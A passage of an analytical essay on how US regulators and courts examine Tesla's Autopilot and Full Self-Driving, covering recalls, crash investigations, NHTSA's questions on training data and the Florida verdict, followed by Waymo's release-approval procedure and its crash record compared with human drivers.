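The completion rate also measures only whether cars have received the new software. A car counts as remedied even if its driver never switches on the optional setting. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the remedy worked. Its reasons, given in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), included 20 crashes in cars with the update: nine frontal, six from loss of grip and five after an accidental override. NHTSA had no record of injuries in any of them.

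The remedy may have helped despite the 20 crashes. They occurred over four and a half months, a rate of between four and five a month. In roughly the last year of its crash review, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. The improvement looks large, but the 20 came from a preliminary count, the update was still spreading through the fleet, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles drivers had covered with the new software. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

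NHTSA also had doubts about the design of the remedy. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off from a menu, even while driving, so the fix for mode confusion depended on owners finding out about it and choosing it. Tesla had also since changed how sensitive the new monitoring was just after Autopilot starts. Unlike a mechanical repair, a wireless remedy can change with the next update, so NHTSA has to keep checking it.

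Koopman told Krisher that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy", and he doubted that much analysis lay behind it. NHTSA asked Tesla about its analysis, including whether it had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent and whether it had tested the changes on human participants. Those were the right questions because the fix depended on how drivers behaved, and no bench test can show whether a larger warning will make a tired driver look up. Cummings was sceptical of driver monitoring because people can keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else. If she is right, even well-designed alerts would have prevented only some of the crashes.

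Tesla's answers were due by 1 July 2024. The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than 31 months after it began and past NHTSA's eight-month target, with no published finding on whether the remedy worked.

### Updates without a recall

Between the recall and the opening of the query, Tesla also released updates to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. It did not include them in the recall, although NHTSA had raised the underlying problems with the company beforehand. The agency asked why, and on what technical or legal grounds Tesla would decline to file another recall. If a company fixes a dangerous fault through an ordinary update, owners may never learn that their cars had it, and the company does not have to report how many cars received the fix.

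In two other cases NHTSA accepted updates without a recall. One involved Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners call their car across a car park with a phone app. The agency opened an investigation in January 2025 after low-speed crashes, mostly into parking gates, parked cars and short bollards. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* describes six updates Tesla released that year. Four dealt with detecting blocked cameras, after two crashes in which snow had covered the cameras. Another improved the response to moving gates, and the last added object detections from a second neural network. Field's (2026) *NHTSA Closes Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature* reports that the agency closed the case on 6 April 2026, having found only minor property damage and no injuries.

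The other case concerned "phantom braking", in which cars slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), some of Tesla's data suggested a regression after the company switched in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Drivers typically lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Tesla released two updates in early 2022, within weeks of the investigation opening. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents but no collisions, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. The agency closed the case in June 2026, more than four years after opening it.

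Both decisions are reasonable. The law concerns unreasonable risk, and a scraped bollard is much less serious than 14 deaths. A company that fixes minor faults quickly should not need a legal procedure for each one. In both cases NHTSA noted that closing the investigation did not mean that no defect existed. The hydroplaning update is harder to classify, because NHTSA considered the 145 loss-of-grip crashes serious enough to include in a defect investigation, but they caused none of the deaths.

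### The Florida verdict

Courts can also judge a design and award money to the people it harmed. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

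McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

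The plaintiffs, whose experts included Cummings, alleged that Autopilot had three design defects: it worked on a road it was not meant for, it checked for hands on the wheel but did not use a camera to watch the driver, and it did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. NHTSA had criticized problems similar to the first two.

Tesla (2025) replied, in a motion to overturn the verdict, that McGee alone had caused the crash. He was speeding, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that the plaintiffs had not named one with all the features they wanted. It also pointed out that McGee had admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

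The point about the accelerator is Tesla's best, because it weakens the claim that better automatic braking would have saved Benavides Leon. It is less persuasive against the claim that Autopilot should not have worked on that road. If Autopilot had been unavailable there, McGee would have had no reason to expect help from it, although nobody can know whether he would have left the phone on the floor. The plaintiffs did not need a car with all three features to make that argument. McGee's admission does not settle the matter, because a jury can blame both a driver for looking away and a manufacturer for making that easier. The jury assigned most of the responsibility to McGee.

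Florida courts also consider whether a product is as safe as consumers expect when they use it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", so foreseeable misuse matters in court much as it does in a hazard analysis. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had written in its August 2025 motion that the court had rejected accusations of bad faith over crash data. But Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that the judge sanctioned the company in October for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

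Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, with support from business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict would punish manufacturers for adding safety features, because each new feature would expose them to claims that they should have added more. It also warns that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would brake for phantom threats more often and might be hit from behind. Drivers' complaints of phantom braking in Teslas show that this trade-off is real. But the braking argument applies to only one of the three alleged defects, since neither monitoring the driver with a camera nor limiting where Autopilot can be used would cause false braking.

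The three states argue that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. This cap would reduce them to about $128 million and leave Tesla owing roughly $170 million in total, still nearly three times the settlement it refused. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

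## Tesla Full Self-Driving: the regulator asks for the training data

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's more ambitious driver assistance system. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane, while FSD also turns at junctions, responds to traffic lights and drives whole routes through cities. Despite its name, it is also a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise. Tesla began releasing it to selected customers in October 2020 as a "beta", an unfinished version that users try out while the developers look for faults. By the end of 2022, anyone in North America who had bought FSD could use it. Tesla's testers were customers who had paid for the software, whereas Uber had trained and paid its test operators, one of whom still stopped watching the road.

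Two early recalls concerned how the beta behaved at junctions. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because the software could roll through a four-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected nobody nearby. Tesla had designed the software to do this, as many human drivers do, and it switched the feature off with a wireless update. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without stopping fully at the stop sign, or cross on a yellow light without enough caution. Tesla sent out another update, but these problems were harder to fix because there was no single feature to switch off.

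In early 2024 Tesla replaced much of its hand-written code for city driving with a neural network that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Salay and colleagues had advised against this design in 2017. A correction to the old code does not automatically carry over to a network trained to replace it.

### Fog, glare and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching its cars from a combination of radar and cameras to cameras alone. Elon Musk, its chief executive, explained on Twitter that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He had a point, since car radars of that period could mistake a bridge or a road sign for an obstacle, and the software had to resolve disagreements between the sensors. But radar works in fog, dust and glare, and without it the car has no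 other long-range sensor to use when the camera image washes out.

During the switch, Tesla added degradation detection, software that is supposed to identify when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In SOTIF terms, glare is a triggering condition, and the warning is meant to give the driver time to take over.

NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) put the number of cars with FSD at 2.4 million. By 18 March 2026 the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem, with one death and one injury, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 cars. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must take this step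 before it can seek a recall. The preliminary evaluation had lasted 17 months, more than twice the agency's target.

NHTSA changed the alleged defect it was investigating. In 2024 it was asking whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility, and by 2026 whether the software detected that its cameras were impaired and warned the driver. Under the second test, a car that cannot drive in fog may still be acceptable if it alerts the driver early enough. A driver at 65 mph who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 111 metres to stop, so the warning has to come almost four seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or alerted the driver immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers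 also revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The crash that killed the pedestrian happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, and it implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA suspects that the updated version has the same weakness as the original. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. A recall would have required Tesla to report how many cars had received the update, as it did with the Autopilot update.

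The count of nine crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD on. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. Engineers use labels both to train a network and to find its failures afterwards. Nine crashes is still a small number among more than three million cars, and nobody can convert it into a rate without knowing how far those cars drove in fog or glare.

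### The letter of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Some of the wording comes from an older template for mechanical parts, so the agency asked about changes to the "material composition" of a driver assistance system. Other questions are ones a machine learning engineer might ask when reviewing a colleague's model.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show |
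|---|---|
| Sizes of the training, validation and test datasets, and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in each | Whether the network had enough examples to learn from, and whether the tests could measure the result |
| Counts of correct warnings, false alarms, correct silences and missed hazards | Which kind of error the detector makes |
| The threshold for a warning, with the date of and reason for every change | Whether Tesla accepted more missed hazards in return for fewer false alarms |
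| Ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the detector | Whether the examples look like the conditions in the crashes |
| Detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much warning time is physically possible |
| The expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update | Whether Tesla checked that its fixes worked |

NHTSA wanted the dataset and error figures for two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The number of test examples matters as much as the score. If a detector catches 19 of 20 foggy scenes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 75 to almost 100 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it catches 1,900 of 2,000, the range is about 94 to 96 percent.

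The question also bears on Tesla's claim on X that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. Recorded miles help a network learn to detect dust only if somebody finds the dusty scenes and puts them in the training set.

Tesla's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a metric, and NHTSA asked what the company counts as a regression and whether the definition has changed. A company that narrows the definition can report fewer regressions without improving the software. NHTSA also asked for comparisons between software versions and for tests run before and after the switch to cameras alone. It requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it described as particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

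NHTSA also asked about "direct photon-counting", which Tesla had presented in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare. It is meant to give the network the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that processing throws away, but it can do less about fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA asked which cars have the feature, how Tesla tested it, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

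The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a user who asked whether he could text while using a particular version, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". These statements are relevant to a defect investigation because the system's safety depends on the driver's attention, and drivers who believe that FSD works in all conditions have less reason to watch the road in fog.

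### False alarms and missed hazards

NHTSA asked about thresholds because a detector of this kind usually produces a score, and engineers choose the score at which the car warns the driver. A lower threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives for 10,000 minutes and that glare or fog dangerously impairs the cameras during 100 of those minutes. False alarms teach drivers to ignore warnings, so suppose they act on 50 percent of warnings at the lowest threshold, 80 percent at the middle one and 95 percent at the highest.

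| Threshold | Dangerous minutes detected | False alarms | Minutes classified correctly | Dangerous minutes in which the driver acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 of 100 | 495 | 95.0% | about 48 |
| 0.6 | 80 of 100 | 99 | 98.8% | 64 |
| 0.9 | 50 of 100 | 10 | 99.4% | about 48 |

The highest threshold has the best overall accuracy, although it misses half of the hazards. A detector that never gave a warning would be right 99 percent of the time, more often than the detector at the lowest threshold. NHTSA could therefore learn almost nothing from one accuracy figure, so it asked for all four counts.

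At the lowest threshold, five warnings in six are false. The detector catches nearly everything, but drivers have learned to ignore its warnings and act no more often than at the highest threshold. The middle threshold protects the most people in this example only because of the assumptions about drivers. Tesla would have to check those assumptions by testing real drivers, and NHTSA asked for such studies. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better detector, which may require another sensor or more training examples of fog.

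Tesla faced a similar choice with the alert itself. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. If most of the red alerts were false, a less prominent one may have annoyed drivers less and kept their trust, but it would also be easier to miss when the danger was real. NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether it had studied the effect on safety. It asked similar questions about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including whether the car then missed more real hazards.

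These questions show that NHTSA's investigators have learned how to examine a trained model. But they have no federal standard to compare the answers with, such as a minimum number of foggy scenes in a dataset or a maximum share of hazards a detector may miss. The agency will therefore have to argue from the crashes that the risk was unreasonable. NHTSA's question about the dataset also did not cover how often Tesla's labels are wrong, although Tesla had already told the agency about its labelling problems.

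Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on regressions, "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. The answer about datasets and thresholds was still due on 12 August. The public may never see the reply. Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of an earlier response in the same case, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The engineering analysis still appears to be open in December 2026, and NHTSA's 18-month target runs until September 2027.

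### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a second investigation of FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Nobody died. In six of the crashes the Tesla drove through a red light into a junction and hit other vehicles, in at least some cases after stopping completely. Other drivers reported that FSD had turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs. Some complained that it had gone straight on from a turn-only lane, one of the faults in the 2023 recall.

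Tesla says FSD needs a fully attentive driver, who remains responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA is examining whether some manoeuvres are so unexpected that even an attentive driver cannot stop them. If a car waiting at a red light pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, and the driver needs two seconds to realise what is happening and brake, the car will have moved four metres and will need about another metre to stop, even with hard braking. At many junctions its nose would then be in or close to the path of crossing traffic. In ISO 26262 terms, the agency is checking the controllability rating against real incidents.

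Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but does not say how. If Tesla only corrected the map of that junction, the network would be as likely as before to misread a similar one elsewhere. In its December *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for the map version in use at each incident and whether the car's perception of the signals conflicted with the map. It also asked for a timeline of each crash and Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports.

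Tesla replied that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned many irrelevant records. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 to read by hand, at about 300 a day, and after that it expected to analyse ten incidents a week. It also complained that answering three large requests at once over the holidays was "unduly burdensome" and lowered the quality of its answers (quoted in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). The complaint is partly reasonable, since NHTSA had asked for dozens of details about every incident. But Tesla can find rare scenes for its training data, so it should also be able to find the times its cars ran a red light.

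NHTSA later gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes, and granted another extension on 20 March. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) described the investigation as still under way in September. NHTSA has published no finding, and the eight-month target passed in June.

### Crash reports that came months late

Both investigations rely partly on crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, its procedure for checking whether a company has met a legal requirement, because many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*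 (2025). The agency listed more than 120 late reports, including one about a crash in the low-visibility case.

This kind of fault can delay repairs as well as reports. Tesla started work on its degradation update the day after it reported the fatal crash. If Tesla had learned of the crash in November 2023, it might have started months earlier. NHTSA has not said when Tesla first received notice of the crash.

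NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and details of communication faults in the cars' own hardware. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for unreported crashes. One question concerned a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver and had not reported. An allegation is enough to require a report, so Tesla's view of the cause would not by itself excuse not reporting the crash.

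Tesla sent an initial response in November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own software and investigations, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The first argument is plausible for a description of how Tesla's cars transmit data, but much weaker for a list of dates on which the company learned of crashes. ABC News reported in September 2026 that this query was also open.

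### How safe does Tesla say FSD is?

Tesla's executives have said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Musk has shown a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims, in a letter published by Markey's office (2026). Drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, they objected to four of Tesla's choices. Tesla compared its air bag crashes with a national figure for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which includes many milder crashes. It compared its cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. It counted a crash only if FSD had been on within five seconds of impact, while the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. And it relied on data sent by the cars, though a severe crash can cut off the transmission.

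An example with invented numbers shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose that, per 100 million miles, Teslas using FSD have 25 crashes that set off an air bag, and average cars have 100 crashes that need a tow truck. FSD then looks four times as safe. If only 50 of those 100 crashes set off an air bag, FSD looks twice as safe when air bag crashes are counted for both. If new cars of all makes have 35 air bag crashes over the same distance, FSD looks 1.4 times as safe as those cars.

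The five-second window is easier to defend. A car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, and a driver who has steered for that distance may have caused the crash alone. The 30-second window suits an early-warning system meant to catch every relevant crash, but it is a poor way to assign blame. NHTSA itself used 15 seconds in its July letter about low visibility. But the senators are right that a short window can leave out crashes in which the driver took over during a dangerous manoeuvre and could not prevent the crash.

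Tesla acknowledges on its safety page that lost mobile connections and damaged hardware can keep it from recording some events. It also says that FSD needs active supervision, so even perfect statistics would measure the software together with a human who corrects its mistakes, and could not show how safe the software would be alone. The senators also quoted former Tesla data labellers who had watched FSD hit a concrete wall and nearly strike children. Their accounts are worth investigating, but labellers may see an unusually large share of failures, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common such events are.

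The public crash reports cannot settle the argument either. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes in July 2026 with Tesla's driver assistance on, four of them fatal. That was a record, but more cars now use the software, and the reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in both crashes the Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes, and that Tesla redacted the reasons. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the same problem with redacted records in November. A car might stop in a motorway lane because of a software fault or because its driver has fallen ill, and outsiders need the written account to tell which.

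The senators wanted NHTSA to make all companies report mileage. The agency had already asked Tesla for its mileage in the red-light case, and in July 2026 it asked for monthly figures since July 2024, with separate totals for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. Its investigators could use those figures to calculate crash rates themselves, though they would still need to adjust for the different roads on which people use each mode.

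### A taxi without pedals

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. These two-seat robotaxis have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so no passenger can take over. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's own certification that the cars comply with all applicable federal safety standards. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification, including how far the certification depends on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply.

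The dispute may depend on the meaning of "applicable". If a standard sets requirements for a brake pedal, a company could argue that the standard does not apply to a car without one. A regulator could answer that the standard is based on the assumption that every car has a pedal, and that the manufacturer needs an exemption to leave it out. The query covers about 1,000 vehicles and concerns their certification, so even a ruling in Tesla's favour would not show that the software drives well.

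On 23 September NHTSA received a separate petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence is thin so far, with four alleged incidents, three video links and no crashes. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition and investigate. The agency has not announced a decision on the petition or a result of the Cybercab query.

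## Waymo's method for deciding that a release is safe enough

A Waymo robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to correct its mistakes, so the company must decide before each release whether the new software can drive alone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and operated in 15 US cities by November 2026. It built its own procedure for judging releases because no federal authority tests its software in advance and, according to Waymo (2025), the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its software is ready.

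### Twelve criteria

Waymo gathers safety evidence from simulation, closed-course tests, drives on public roads and monitoring after release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and other Waymo employees, explains how the company uses that evidence to make a decision. Waymo reviews each candidate for release, a particular combination of hardware and software for a particular use, against twelve criteria.

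| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering work | Hazard analysis; cybersecurity; testing against written requirements |
| Driving | Avoiding collisions that others provoke; predicted collision rate; needless stops and strandings; traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations that could cause severe injuries |
| Known problems | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause; risks still open; problems found in service |

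Two of the criteria depend heavily on simulation. For collision avoidance, Waymo stages conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light, and compares the software with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. Waymo rates the software as better than, equal to or worse than the model in each scene, and each group of scenes has a minimum score.

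Waymo predicts a release's collision rate by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how such events could have turned out. It then compares the predicted rate, broken down by severity, with a human benchmark and with its own earlier releases. Comparing it with earlier releases can reveal a regression before the new version carries passengers.

The criterion for severe injuries includes a search for unknown hazards similar to SOTIF's. Waymo tracks how often it finds new kinds of dangerous situations.

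### What Waymo kept from the car standards

Waymo's top-level goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", the principle behind both ISO 26262 and SOTIF. Its hazard analysis covers malfunctions, as ISO 26262 requires, and foreseeable misuse and weaknesses in parts that work as designed, as SOTIF requires. The terms "acceptance criteria" and "validation targets" also come from SOTIF. Waymo writes requirements and tests against them, as in the V-model.

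The ASIL ratings are not among the twelve criteria. Waymo's hazard analysis estimates how likely a hazard is and how badly it could hurt someone, but omits controllability, which would be of little use in a car without a driver. To judge the driving itself, Waymo mainly compares it with human driving and with target rates. These comparisons work with any model, so Waymo can make them even though a neural network has no readable logic to inspect.

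Waymo also repeats the approval for each release. Under ISO 26262, a team builds one safety argument for a product and revises it when something changes. In its safety case, Waymo instead argues that its approval process, applied properly, will keep producing acceptably safe releases. UL 4600 allows this kind of argument.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason not to propose an industry standard yet, but a weaker reason to keep Waymo's own thresholds private. An outsider can learn that Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with a benchmark, but not how far short of the benchmark a release would have to fall for Waymo to stop it.

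### Who approves a release

Each criterion has an owner, a specialist who runs the analysis and writes a report on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical and business managers reads the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the final decision. The same three levels set the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a threshold for a release that has just missed it.

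The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. A mileage cap limits the expected harm, which is the crash rate multiplied by the distance. Suppose Waymo cannot tell whether a version will cause one serious crash in 50 million miles or one in 10 million. If the board allows a million miles before the next review, the expected number of serious crashes in that period is at most 0.1.

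Waymo weighs all twelve criteria together because it has no valid way to add a cybersecurity risk to a collision rate. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, but a single event has blocked a deployment in the past, according to Favarò and colleagues. This method lets experienced people use their judgement, but it also lets them explain away a bad result. Much depends on how independent they are. Separate people write the safety case and run the tests, and a further reviewer checks their work for bias, but every group involved, including the reviewer, is part of Waymo.

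Waymo's remote assistance staff advise cars in confusing situations, and the company reports that an independent auditor found this programme in line with industry best practice. The audit is useful after what happened at Cruise, but it does not cover the decision to release software. The crash record is the most important outside check on that decision.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95 percent intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, with the human crash rate treated as exactly known.

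| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
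| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Careful driving is better at preventing a car from hitting others than from being hit.

Waymo chose the method, supplied the mileage and calculated the results, though the method has been peer-reviewed and anyone can download the data. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. It covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, a period in which Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver.

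Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped bumper, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the two sets of records comparable, three researchers read the account of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Two of the three had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable. Of 736 crashes, 159 met this standard, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars.

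Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another car twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

The study is not fully independent, because it uses mileage data from Waymo, and Waymo's website lists an IIHS executive among its research partners. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage data because it compares only the mix of crash types. It finds the same pattern, with junction and single-vehicle crashes making up smaller shares of the total, but its method cannot show whether crashes are rarer overall.

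### Objections to the comparison

The result depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) put them at 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records and divides the recorded number by 0.68 to correct for them. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers either way, with 90 percent fewer by its own count and 76 percent fewer by IIHS's. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent.

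The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that beating this average does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo is right about the data, but the public may reasonably expect a robotaxi to be safer than a drunk driver.

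A related complaint is that Waymo is compared with the average car, which is old. Studies by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, therefore also compared Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent rarer than those for all drivers and 90 percent rarer than those for drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

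Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. Waymo reasonably answers that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an air bag in any vehicle were also 82 percent rarer. However, neither study can fully adjust for differences in the kind of driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's weighting by district should remove some of this difference, but it does not adjust for the time of day.

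### A good average and a closed freeway

An average safety record can stay excellent while a new hazard appears, especially if the hazard has not yet caused a crash. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem continued when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

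California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo pointed out that the cars near the Highway 101 site did not hit anything or hurt anyone. It also restricted its freeway driving in other states while it evaluated its performance.

None of this could have affected the 82 percent figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a reliable result. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone also isn't counted as a crash, although road workers were still in danger. Besides crash rates, Waymo's procedure includes criteria for traffic rules and for problems found in service. Those criteria should have caught the construction hazard, but either they missed it or the fixes did not work.

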